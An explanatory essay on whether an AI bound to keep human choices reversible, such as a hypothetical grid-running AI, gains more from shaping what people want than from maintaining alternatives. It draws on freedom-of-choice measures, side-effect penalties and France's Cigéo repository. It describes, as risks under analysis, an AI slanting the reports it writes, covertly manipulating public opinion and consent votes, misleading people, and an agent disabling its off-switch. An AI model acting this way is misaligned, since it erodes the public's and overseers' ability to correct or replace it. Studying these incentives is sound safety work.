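# Is it cheaper for an AI to change what people want than to keep their choices reversible?

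## What are the two paths, and why might changing people's wants be the cheaper one?

Much of AI safety research is about how people can correct an AI system, by stopping, overruling or replacing it, after they have come to depend on it. One proposal is a *reversibility mandate*, a rule that the AI itself must keep people able to undo its decisions or return to an earlier arrangement. Some published designs come close to this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a robot whose objective is to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. The robot would probably let people pause it, unless they relied on it so heavily that even a pause would disempower them. It would probably also prevent them from destroying it.

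An AI required to keep people's choices reversible can comply by keeping the alternatives in working order. It might get by with less upkeep if few people wanted those alternatives, and an AI that can influence people can affect how many do. *Preference shaping* means changing what people want, by argument, by selecting what they see, or by altering the conditions in which their wants form. It makes sense to treat the claim that this second path takes fewer resources as a conjecture, because nobody seems to have made exactly this comparison. Researchers have supplied its parts, mostly while writing about chatbots and recommender systems (the software that picks what a website shows each visitor).

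### An AI that runs the grid

Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid. It forecasts demand, schedules power stations and reroutes current when a line fails. By law, the country must remain able to go back to human operation. This requires keeping trained operators on the payroll, running drills in which they take over the controls for a night, and maintaining spare control rooms with their own communications. None of this generates electricity, and in a good year the country never needs it.

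Alternatively, the AI could lead the public to stop wanting human operation. If it also drafts reliability reports for ministers and answers customers' calls about their bills, it can regularly present human operators as slow and prone to error, which may even be true. The law would remain in force, but people decide how strictly to enforce it, how much to spend on it and whether to repeal it. If voters lose interest, parliament may well cut the drills, and after some years nobody would be able to run the grid by hand.

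In this story, the *demand for alternatives* has fallen. This is the share of people who want an option other than the present one to stay available, and how strongly they want it. Strength can matter more than numbers. A country where most people vaguely like the idea of human operators may defend the drills less well than one where a twentieth of the population would vote on that issue alone. The effect of falling demand also depends on how the mandate measures compliance. If it penalises the AI for each refused request to return to human operation, the AI faces no penalty once people stop making requests. If it tests whether operators can restart the network by hand, public indifference helps the AI only once people stop insisting on the test.

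### Beliefs, wants and behaviour

An AI could lower that demand without changing what anyone wants. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists behaviour, beliefs and preferences as separate things that an AI system may have an incentive to alter. A voter who hears that human operators caused most of the last decade's blackouts may stop supporting the drills because her beliefs have changed, though she still wants a reliable supply. A voter who gives up on a petition because the form takes forty minutes has changed only her behaviour. If she no longer cares whether people could ever take the grid back, her wants have changed. The distinction matters for cost because much of the old demand should come back if a newspaper corrects a false figure about blackouts or a campaigner shortens the form, but no fix that simple restores a want.

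In practice these overlap. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. On their account, behaviour also shapes preferences, because people often come to like something after doing it and tend to prefer what they find easy. An operator who seldom drills will find manual control harder and may come to dislike it. Franklin and colleagues also describe how economists and online platforms infer what people want from what they do. A mandate that measured demand by counting petitions would share that method's weakness, since a lack of petitions could mean that the public is either contented or discouraged.

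Preference shaping is sometimes welcome, and pupils and patients may ask for it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to separate welcome from unwelcome shaping. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and quite content, which might have horrified her when she made the request. Similarly, the public that passed the grid law might have been horrified that people twenty years later do not miss it, so the later public's contentment alone cannot settle whether the AI behaved well.

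*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes handling such cases by using people's *meta-preferences*, their wants about their own wants, to limit how far a system may shift their preferences or beliefs. For the grid AI, such a limit would penalize the second path if someone could enforce it.

### What counts as a cost

For an AI, a cost is anything that lowers its score under the objective it pursues. There are three kinds of cost. The first is resources, such as computing time, equipment and staff hours, that could have served another purpose. The second is worse performance on the AI's other goals. For example, human operators may run the grid less efficiently on a drill night than the AI would, which lowers the AI's reliability score. The third is expected penalties, meaning the size of each penalty multiplied by its probability. Suppose the objective deducts 500 points if anyone discovers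 an attempt to mislead the public, and the chance of discovery is one in ten. The attempt then has an expected cost of 50 points, even if it changes no one's mind.

Money can stand in for all of this in an example, but how much money each item is worth depends on the objective. An AI scored only on avoiding minutes of lost supply would lose no points for building a spare control room, however much taxpayers paid for it, but could lose many for running a drill that risked a ten-minute blackout. A path that takes little government money can therefore score badly on the AI's objective, and an expensive path can score well.

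Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduces Alice, add an opportunity cost of influence. Changing someone often takes time, and the AI could have used that time to earn reward from the person as they already were. An AI has an *influence incentive* when it scores better under its objective by changing people, so the eventual gain has to exceed the opportunity cost. Their formal definition is a little stricter. It requires every policy that is optimal under the objective to make the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing.

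In their toy example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates the idea, so the first act of influence earns the AI a reward of −100. Once converted, he rates each further act at +100, so the AI's total reward returns to zero after two steps and becomes positive at the third. The AI has to keep influencing Bob, because he reverts as soon as it does nothing. But the converted Bob enjoys the material that keeps him converted, so this upkeep adds to the AI's reward, where one would expect it to subtract.

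The second path intuitively seems cheaper because operators must be paid every year the mandate lasts, while influence may cost a lot at the start and little afterwards. The comparison changes if the public needs constant persuading and resents it. The example also assumes Bob's enthusiasm, which a country's voters might not share.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers the algorithms that select content on social media, which companies typically design to maximise clicks. Russell argues that such an algorithm can get more clicks by making users more predictable than by only learning what they like and supplying it, because it is easier to choose items that a predictable user will click. Each item shown also affects the user's mind, so an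 algorithm that learns which sequences of items bring the most clicks over time will learn to make users more predictable. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable in what they click, and so expects the algorithm to push users towards extremes. Rohin Shah notes in his summary of the book that the algorithms do this despite their lack of intelligence.

In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists as an open problem how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change human preferences to satisfy them more easily. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) extends the worry to the more deferential machines he proposes, which treat human preferences as something to learn. Such a machine might still gradually shift those preferences by subtly changing people's surroundings. Russell compares this to the way culture and propaganda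 bring people to comply with existing power structures.

The reasoning holds for a system that plans ahead and can change what people want without too much effort. It is less clear whether it described real platforms when Russell wrote the book. Making a person more predictable is slow and uncertain, and a recommender may gain far more by showing people what they already like, so researchers have since tested the mechanism in simulations. Applying the reasoning to the grid AI takes a further step, because changed wants help it only if they loosen its mandate, whereas a recommender is rewarded directly by clicks.

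In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues write that a system that can influence humans with little effort will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends in some way on what humans do. Where changing people is impossible or too difficult to be worth it, they write, the incentive will probably be absent. Even with the incentive, a system may not learn to influence people if it has had too little data, training or capacity.

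Another version comes from an online debate among AI safety researchers about corrigibility, the readiness of an AI to accept correction. One writer argued that an AI seeking its overseers' approval has reason to turn them into yes-men. Critics replied that an AI that picks each action for the immediate approval it would earn has no stake in what its overseers approve of later, and that an AI sufficiently unsure of human values would hold back. The writer withdrew the word "yes-men" but still thought such an AI would have an incentive to corrupt its overseers' judgement. That weaker claim is more useful here because the grid AI only needs the public to stop asking about the drills, not to flatter it.

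An AI can also change what people want without disobeying them. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* describes a system that faithfully carries out every instruction but influences which instructions it receives. To an outside observer, people decide and the AI follows. Clark (2026) comes closest to comparing the two paths in *The Veto Variable*, which argues that an AI that treats its goal as settled will either comply with the people who can override it or influence them, depending on which is cheaper.

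### Reasons to doubt it

All these arguments assume that influencing people takes little effort, and there are four reasons to doubt that. The most obvious is that people resist. An AI's arguments may barely change their minds, or the change may fade and the AI would have to start again. One bad winter blackout could undo years of work on the public's opinion of human operators.

An AI might try to avoid resistance by hiding what it is doing. Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and they observe that people may fail to resist influence they cannot see. But the AI could be caught, and the damage could go well beyond a fine. If a country learned that its grid AI had been slanting the reliability reports, it might want human operators back more than it ever had.

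Different groups may also want human operation for different reasons. An engineers' union may want it to protect jobs, the army may want it in case of war, and some citizens may want it on principle. A message that wins over one group can make another more resistant, so the AI would have to work on each group separately. Even then, a small group that cares a great deal could keep the law in force.

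Finally, a persuader needs an audience. *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* concedes that present recommendation systems have narrow channels of influence and limited models of their users, and an AI that schedules power stations may have even less of both. The grid AI in the example could slant its reports only because somebody had also given it the job of writing them. Without that job, it would have to find an audience, which takes resources and gives people a reason to question why it is trying to reach voters.

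## Which reversibility rules would reward an AI for changing what people want?

An audience helps the grid AI only if a change in public opinion would improve its score, which depends on how the law defines compliance. Under a *demand-weighted measure*, the AI earns points for each option it keeps open, weighted by how much people want that option or are likely to want it. Under a *demand-independent measure*, an option counts if people could attain it, whatever they now want. A *consent rule* has no running score and requires the AI to keep every option open until people give it up, after which the option may lapse.

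A minister who told officials to preserve the alternatives the public cares about would be choosing a demand-weighted measure, probably without realizing there were other measures to choose from.

### Weighting options by demand

Economists developed this measure to explain why people value options they may never use. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and one item from it later. They consider a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. The usual explanation is that they don't yet know what they will want.

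Kenneth Arrow turned the idea into a measure of freedom in 1995, and Arrow (2006), in *Freedom and Social Choice*, still mildly supported it. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out the formula in a survey of such measures. Written for a menu M, it is:

V(M) = p₁ × (value of the best option in M under taste 1) + p₂ × (value of the best option in M under taste 2) + …

Each p is the probability that the person turns out to have that taste. She learns her taste after choosing the menu but before choosing from it, so whatever her taste is, she gets her favourite of the options still available.

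For the grid, suppose for illustration that 60% of people value AI operation at 10 and human operation at 4, while the other 40% value them at 2 and 8. Suppose also that these shares are the chances that each group's preference will prevail when the country next decides. Keeping both options is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, while keeping only AI operation is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Keeping human operation available therefore adds 2.4. This is its *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while future wants or facts are uncertain.

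Now suppose the AI's reports and phone calls shift the split to 95% and 5%. Keeping both options is worth 9.9 and AI operation alone is worth 9.6, so keeping human operation available adds only 0.3. The AI's score has risen from 9.2 to 9.9 without adding any options. The AI also has much less reason to maintain human operation. If doing so lowered its score by one point, it would maintain human operation before the shift but not afterwards.

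The score rises in this example because people who prefer AI operation are easier to please. Their favourite is worth 10 to them, while the other group's favourite is worth only 8. If these values were swapped, the same shift would lower the score for keeping both options from 8.8 to 8.1, and the option value of human operation would still fall from 3.2 to 0.4. So an AI that keeps both options gains from converting people only when the converts are easier to satisfy, but an AI that would like to end the upkeep can gain either way, if the upkeep takes enough resources.

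Foster quotes Arrow's view that freedom must be "grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". If everyone's taste is certain and the same, the formula gives no value to any option except the favourite. An AI could therefore reduce the value the formula gives the alternatives to almost nothing by making the public uniform and predictable. Russell's content-selection algorithm had an incentive to make people predictable because predictable people click more, and the grid AI would have the same incentive because predictable people need fewer alternatives.

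The formula was never meant to deal with tampering with preferences. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate choosing a career. He writes that nature, her mother or Jill herself could determine which of her possible preferences becomes real. Who or what determines it may affect how free the process was, but the formula measures only her opportunities. Elsewhere he imagines a village chieftain who presses Jill to adopt his preferences. He calls this preference manipulation, and thinks it may change how we judge her choice even if she ends up in the career she would have chosen freely. An AI with V(M) as its objective would have the chieftain's influence, and using that influence would raise its score.

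One fix is to freeze the shares at 60% and 40% on the day the law takes effect. The AI would then gain nothing from persuasion. But it would have to keep serving what people wanted that day, even after many of them had died or changed their minds for good reasons.

### Ignoring demand altogether

A simpler repair is to ignore tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for ranking menus by freedom. First, all menus with a single option offer equal freedom. Second, two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Third, adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one from both, doesn't change their ranking. Only ranking menus by their number of options satisfies all three. The grid then scores two with the option of human operation and one without it, so an AI gains nothing by changing public opinion.

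A count of options can still go wrong if the AI influences what qualifies as an option. It could close the control rooms, add a "cautious mode" to its own software and still report two ways of running the grid. One proposal Foster mentions would help by measuring how much the options differ in their characteristics.

AI safety researchers reached similar measures from another direction. They wanted to stop an AI from wrecking things that its designers had forgotten to mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the present state of the world with a baseline, such as the state that would exist if the AI had done nothing. For every possible state, they calculate how easily the AI could reach it, on a scale from 0 for never to 1 for at once. *Relative reachability* penalises the average loss:

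penalty = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability from the present state, 0)

A state adds to the penalty if it has become harder to reach and adds nothing if it has become easier to reach. The penalty is averaged across states because a cruder one, based only on whether the AI could return to the baseline, is as large for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

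The baseline matters as much as the average. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the AI takes the dish off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. A reversibility law that used conditions on its first day as the baseline could lead the grid AI to obstruct citizens who had decided to demolish an old power station. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

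*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a set of auxiliary goals alongside its main task. For each auxiliary goal, the AI estimates how well it could do from here on if it took a proposed action, and how well if it did nothing. Its reward is then:

reward = task reward − λ × (sum of the absolute differences between the two estimates) ÷ scale

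The scale stops the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards from mattering, and λ sets how cautious the AI is. In small grid puzzles, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent many kinds of damage. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that one was enough in more complicated settings. This is probably because the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others, so designers can protect a good deal without knowing what people want.

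Choosing λ is harder. When λ was above 1, the agent in the puzzles never reached the goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method for offering no principled way to set λ, and proposes adjusting λ while the system runs to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

Neither attainable utility preservation nor relative reachability includes what people want in its penalty. Attainable utility preservation may still discourage some preference shaping, because it penalises gains in the AI's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues count gains so that an AI cannot improve its position by hiding from shutdown. A more compliant public would presumably make many of the AI's auxiliary goals easier to pursue, which would increase the penalty. Relative reachability would not penalise that gain because it counts only losses.

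Both methods measure what the AI could bring about, though, and people may be unable to bring it about themselves. A grid AI that could hire and train new operators at any time would be able to restore human operation, even if the country could never do so against the AI's wishes.

Delayed effects are another weakness. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an AI puts a vase on a conveyor belt and then does nothing, the baseline already includes the broken vase by the time it breaks. They correct for this by projecting what would happen if the AI did nothing further. Turner and colleagues tested an agent without such projections, and it failed a test in which it could disable its own off-switch. They explain the failure with a simplified case in which staying switched on is the only auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch then incurs a penalty of only 1 before scaling, whereas comparing with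 actually being off would give about 250, using the discount for delay from their tests.

Persuasion can take years to work. If the grid AI slants its reports this year and parliament cuts the drills five years later, a penalty that covers only the next few months won't count the cut as the AI's doing. A demand-independent measure therefore removes the direct reward for changing what people want, but the AI may still save on upkeep if its persuasion leads people to dismantle the alternative and the penalty doesn't count that loss against it.

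### Measuring what people could attain

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, instead measures what people could do. It defines a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all those in which human operators run the grid. For each person and goal, the robot estimates a capability, C, which is the chance that the person would attain the goal if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The estimate allows for her mistakes and for how the robot and other people would behave.

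The robot then raises every capability to a power above 1, adds the results over all possible goals and takes the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham suggest squaring, which gives:

individual power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Squaring gives more weight to reliable choices. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, each outcome has a capability of one half, so the squares add up to 1 and she has log₂(1) = 0 bits of power.

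We can apply this to the grid by ignoring delay and assuming there are only two goals, AI operation and human operation. If the operators are well practised, a citizen who could obtain either has 1 bit of power. If they are so out of practice that a manual restart would work only half the time, she has log₂(1 + 0.25), or about 0.32 bits. If the control rooms no longer exist, she has 0 bits. The robot combines these figures across people, giving the most weight to those with the least power, and then across time and uncertain futures.

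The sum gives equal weight to every goal a person might have, and the AI forms no beliefs about which goals people actually have. The capability for human operation depends on whether a citizen could attain it if she wanted it, so it is the same whether 40% of the public wants it or 5%. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing what people want, and it loses points if the change leads to the control rooms being closed.

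Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested an earlier version of this robot in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a human from the square the human wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without ever guessing which square was the goal. This suggests that a robot can help people without learning what they want, though the test used a very simple world with one simulated human.

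A measure that doesn't depend on what people want may also miss the political part of losing an option. To estimate one citizen's capability, the robot averages other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose the AI has talked nearly everyone out of wanting human operators. A citizen who still wants them has few allies and little chance of winning a vote. But the robot's estimate would still include support from people who might have agreed with her, at least until someone cut the drills. This is an inference from the definition of the measure.

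Heitzig and Potham warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. In a winter shortage, for example, each town might save electricity if it thought the others would, so the robot could falsely tell each one that the rest had already agreed. The researchers suggest penalising the robot for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its model predicts. Without this penalty, an AI with no reason to change what people want might still have a reason to mislead them.

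They also worry about who writes the list of goals. If the list counts fifty varieties of AI operation as separate goals and human operation as only one, losing human operation hardly changes the total. Making every possible state of the world a goal would avoid the need for a separate list, but the result would still depend on how the AI's model divides the world into states.

### Are the options worth having?

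The main objection to counting options is that it ignores their quality. Foster adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which one menu contains a "great", a "terrific" and a "wonderful" option and another contains a "bad", an "awful" and a "dismal" one. The two menus offer equal freedom if we only count options. Foster rejects the assumption that we cannot tell which options people would prefer, since their preferences are often known. Under a reversibility mandate that counts options, the AI might spend public money preserving ways of running the grid that no reasonable country would use.

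*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* contains a partial reply. Because people make more mistakes when they face more options, its robot would not keep adding options indefinitely. In a simple case, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right option and ζ is the power to which the robot raises each capability. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. This limits the number of options but does not distinguish good ones from bad ones.

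Other economists combine the number of options with the quality of the best one. Foster describes one ranking that compares menus by their best option and breaks ties by the number of options, and another that does the reverse. An AI can change the first ranking by changing which option people consider best. The second uses preferences only when two menus are the same size, so most of the original objection remains.

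A better reply, at least for someone drafting a mandate, is what Foster calls *effective freedom*, which uses a list of tastes that people might have but no probabilities. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's under every taste on the list. Adding the "dismal" option to the "wonderful" one doesn't increase freedom, because it isn't better under any of the tastes. Adding human operation to AI operation does, as long as human operation is better under at least one taste on the list. It doesn't matter whether 40% of the public has that taste or 5%, so the AI gains only if it can get the taste removed from the list.

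Effective freedom cannot rank many pairs of menus, because one taste favours the first menu and another favours the second. An AI that has to weigh an option against its upkeep needs a number. Foster offers one, which counts every option that the menu makes unnecessary. An option is unnecessary if, under each taste on the list, the menu contains something at least as good. If the list is fixed, this number also does not depend on how popular each taste is.

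Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns people's goals and weights each goal by how likely it is. That would make the robot more useful, but it would also bring back the incentive to influence what people want. In the example of the operators whose manual restart works half the time, weights of 60% for AI operation and 40% for human operation give a weighted sum of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, or −0.51 bits. If the AI shifts the weights to 95% and 5%, the sum rises to about 0.96, or −0.06 bits. The AI gains almost half a bit without making either goal easier to attain. Under the original formula, the figure would stay at 0.32 bits.

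This too is an inference, and it depends on the robot updating its estimate after the public has changed. Heitzig and Potham note that designers could adjust how quickly the robot learns and forgets people's goals. Slower learning would delay the reward for influencing people, but only fixed weights would remove it. Any measure that uses current preferences to decide which options are worth having has the same problem, unless the AI can't affect those preferences.

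### Letting people give an option up

A consent rule leaves the question of quality to the public. If people think human operation is no longer worth having, they can vote to abandon it, and until then the AI has to maintain it. The closest published behaviour is again in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Its robot may ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order, despite the delay, because the order could be a mistake. It eventually obeys, because a person who could never get the order carried out would lack the power to attain that goal.

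An AI under a consent rule gains nothing from changing opinion unless the shift reaches the threshold in the law. Just reaching it is enough to free the AI permanently from the work of keeping choices reversible, so the size of the shift it needs depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

Under a consent rule, the AI also needs the shift in what people want to last only until the vote. Under a demand-weighted measure, it has to keep demand low, because its score would fall again if people came to want human operation back. After a consent vote, regret may come too late, since the operators will have taken other jobs and the control rooms may have become offices. A persuasive effect that fades within a month could be enough if the vote took place in the first week. Lawmakers could require several votes, years apart, which would force the AI to renew its influence or find a more lasting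 way to change what people want.

A vote is also a record of behaviour, and the AI may be able to change it without changing what anyone wants. Foster describes two other ways to corrupt Jill's choice. Her society could remove engineering from her options before she chooses, or an official could choose for her. Similarly, a grid AI that drafts budgets might give ministers three plans, none of which funds the drills. The law could refuse to recognise consent given under such conditions, but a court would then have to establish how the public came to agree. Much of the court's evidence would be in reliability reports that the grid AI wrote.

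## What does it cost to keep choices reversible?

Even if a grid AI wrote honest reports and left public opinion alone, keeping alternatives available would still require spending and sacrifices. The country would bear losses while the AI waited for better information or a confirmed order before taking an irreversible step. Operators, drills and control rooms would need funding to stay usable. The country would also lose the benefits of plans that the AI had to drop because they needed an irreversible step.

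### Waiting before an irreversible step

Postponing an irreversible decision is sometimes worthwhile because the decision-maker may learn something that changes it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, showed this for decisions such as whether to develop a tract of wild land. The expected gain from postponing is called the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better of two immediate commitments, to develop now or to preserve forever.

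Suppose the AI proposes rebuilding the grid so that only software can run it. For illustration, the rebuilt grid would bring the country €10 million in a first period and €60 million in a second, through lower costs and extra exports. The present grid brings nothing extra in the first period. In the second, it is worth €100 million if the AI proves unreliable, because human operators can step in, and €20 million if the AI proves reliable. The chance that it proves unreliable is 40%, and everyone will know by the start of the second period. In millions of euros, the choices are worth:

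- rebuild now: 10 + 60 = 70
- never rebuild: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52
- wait, then decide: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76

An analyst who compared only the first two would recommend rebuilding now. Waiting is better because the country can rebuild if the AI proves reliable and keep the present grid if it doesn't. The quasi-option value is 76 − 70 = 6.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, separates the value of information from the cost of getting it. If the country had to choose for the second period in advance, it would choose the rebuilt grid and get 60. Knowing the facts first raises this to 76, so the information is worth 16. To get it, the country gives up the 10 it would have earned in the first period.

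If rebuilding brought 20 in the first period, rebuilding now would be worth 80 and waiting would be worth 4 less. With the original figures, waiting is also worse if the country learns nothing in the meantime, because it would then rebuild in the second period and get 60 instead of 70. Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only because the decision maker learns in the meantime. This is a problem for a country whose grid AI writes the reliability reports, because it may learn from a year's delay only what the AI includes in them. In the original example, waiting is better as long as the chance that the AI proves unreliable is above 25%. Persuading ministers that the chance is 10% would make the delay look wasteful, even if the AI were no more reliable than before.

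Economists have found few real cases in which to measure quasi-option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than correctly estimating the ordinary values of forest and farmland. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing at once, without another year to learn, came to more than 75% of what they would pay on average. These results are too far apart to suggest a typical figure. The OECD also warns that waiting can itself do irreversible harm, as when a government postpones action on climate change and the planet keeps warming.

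Asking for confirmation is a much shorter delay. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* calculates how often a robot should ask. In its model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order with probability ε. The robot commits to act once it has k matching orders, and starts a new round if the orders differ. Each order takes one time step, and each step multiplies the value of success by a discount factor γ. The person's discounted chance of getting what she wants is:

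γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ ÷ [1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ)]

With an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to 0.891 if the robot obeys the first order, 0.964 if it waits for a second and 0.958 if it waits for a third. So the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys, which leaves the person better off despite the small delay. If she were in more of a hurry, with a discount factor of 0.9, the figure would be 0.81 with one order and about 0.77 with two, so the robot would obey at once.

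In the model, each mistake is an independent slip. But a minister who believes a false report will give the same wrong order twice, so asking her to confirm it won't catch the mistake.

### A century of upkeep

French law requires keeping an alternative available for nuclear waste. Andra, the country's radioactive waste agency, plans to bury France's most dangerous nuclear waste about 500 metres down in clay near the village of Bure, in the east. The repository, called Cigéo, would hold 83,000 cubic metres of waste. Andra expects to store the first packages around 2050, and operation could last 150 years.

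Anccli's *Les revues de réversibilité* (2025) quotes the law, which defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages, or to reconsider earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Under the text that the Assemblée nationale adopted in 2016, the licence must set a reversibility period of at least 100 years, and only a new law can authorise final closure. Unless parliament changes these rules, the duty lasts at least a century whether or not anyone wants the waste back, and after that closure still needs parliament's consent.

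Amblard and Salmon (2026), in *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo*, a review for the French parliament, describe the engineering needed to keep nuclear waste packages retrievable. The packages must be standardised, and strong enough to hold their contents despite age and handling. Each storage cell needs enough free space for a machine to grip a package, and must withstand pressure from the clay, which tends to squeeze it, for more than 100 years. The most radioactive packages will lie in a row inside narrow horizontal tubes over 100 metres long. Remote-controlled robots will handle the packages, so the robots and the rolling gear must also stay in good condition. The packages' outer casings will corrode, and robots may have to clean them before pulling them out. At least every five years, Andra must review how it is implementing reversibility.

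The cost of reversibility is hard to isolate. In Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jacques Percebois* (2014), the chairman of a parliamentary inquiry complained that witnesses could not estimate the cost of disposing of the waste until legislators defined "reversibility". An official estimate in 2005 put the cost of the whole repository at €16.5 billion. In January 2016 the energy minister set a target of €25 billion over 140 years, although Andra had proposed €34.5 billion, according to a later hearing at the Assemblée nationale. World Nuclear News' *Andra updates French repository cost estimate* reports that Andra's next estimate ranged from €26.1 billion to €37.5 billion at 2012 prices. In 2026 the government settled on €37 billion. Amblard and Salmon quote a director of Orano, one of the companies that pay for Cigéo, who put the increase at only 15% after inflation.

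Reversibility accounts for only part of these totals, and a cell that keeps its shape for a century helps both the robots that put waste in and any robots that later remove it. The totals still give a rough upper limit on the cost of reversibility. A witness whom Amblard and Salmon interviewed said that the whole of Cigéo costs about 1% to 2% of what France spends on producing nuclear electricity. Keeping the waste retrievable must therefore cost less than that, which seems affordable for a rich country.

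Actually retrieving the waste would cost extra. Jacques Percebois, an economist on the commission that evaluates French research on nuclear waste, told the 2014 inquiry that retrieval would always be possible but very expensive, and would get harder over time. Similarly, the country pays for grid drills every year, but it pays the full cost of returning to human operation only if it returns.

### Is the French mandate worth the money?

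Safety is one of the main objections to keeping the waste retrievable. Once Andra closes the repository, the clay contains the waste without human help. Until then, people and machines have to keep it safe, and moving a package back to the surface exposes workers to radiation and risks dropping the package or starting a fire. Amblard and Salmon conclude that France has to balance the best possible containment against retrievability. They quote an Andra brochure saying that retrieval should bring some advantage over the original decision to store the waste, and they note that some people will find this contrary to the spirit of the law. A grid AI could use a similar rule to its advantage. If it required a good reason for every return to human operation and judged the reasons itself, people would formally have the option but could seldom use it.

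Other critics doubt that retrieval is a real option. A parliamentary inquiry found that it seemed possible only in the first decades of operation, according to an extract reproduced on the website Bure-en-Retz. An environmental group told the inquiry that retrieval was technically unthinkable. Amblard and Salmon accept that each step towards closure will make retrieval harder, and suggest that parliament re-examine the practical arrangements around 2040, before any waste arrives.

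A group at the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) quotes an opponent of Cigéo who calls reversibility merely a way to get decisions through, with no guarantee of real safety. If that is right, promising reversibility can itself weaken opposition, because people may accept a project more easily if they think they can undo it later. An AI could advertise the control rooms to reassure the public and then let them decay.

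*Évaluation socioéconomique du projet global Cigéo* (2020), a study by the consultancy Citizing for Andra, comes closest to calculating whether flexibility is worth paying for, though it does not price retrievability. It compares building Cigéo as planned with several ways of searching for a better technology. It makes the comparison for a future where institutions stay strong and for one where they slowly weaken, using three discount rates in each. A discount rate sets how much less a euro counts for each year before it is spent.

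In Joly (2023), *Comment prendre en compte le très long terme et l'incertitude*, starting Cigéo while also paying for research into alternatives always cost more than simply building it, because the research added expense without reducing the accident risk. Postponing Cigéo and doing the research first was cheaper than building it straight away in two of the six cases, both with strong institutions and an intermediate or high discount rate. With weak institutions, building Cigéo was always the cheapest option, because people have to keep waste in surface stores safe.

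Postponement also risked destroying the option that France was trying to preserve. Reza Lahidji, an economist who advised on the study, points out in Joly that France could lose the site at Bure if it delayed too long, and that American experience suggests a new one would be very hard to find.

The discount rate matters just as much for the grid. At 4.5%, the standard rate for French public projects at the time, spending €1 million a year on drills for a century has a present value of about €22 million. At 1%, it is about €63 million. An AI that cares little about the distant future would find a century of upkeep fairly cheap, so it would have less reason to spend heavily now on changing what people want.

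Someone has to fund upkeep, even when it is cheap. ASNR (2025), the French nuclear safety authority, warned that underestimating the cost of the Cigéo repository could eventually leave too little money to build, run, close and monitor it safely.

### Gains that need an irreversible step

How much an AI loses when an irreversible plan is ruled out depends on its next-best plan. Suppose rebuilding the grid so that only software could control it would add 12 points to the AI's reliability score, and a design that kept manual switches would add 9. If a mandate ruled out the first design, the AI would lose 3 points. If no design with manual switches worked, it would lose all 12.

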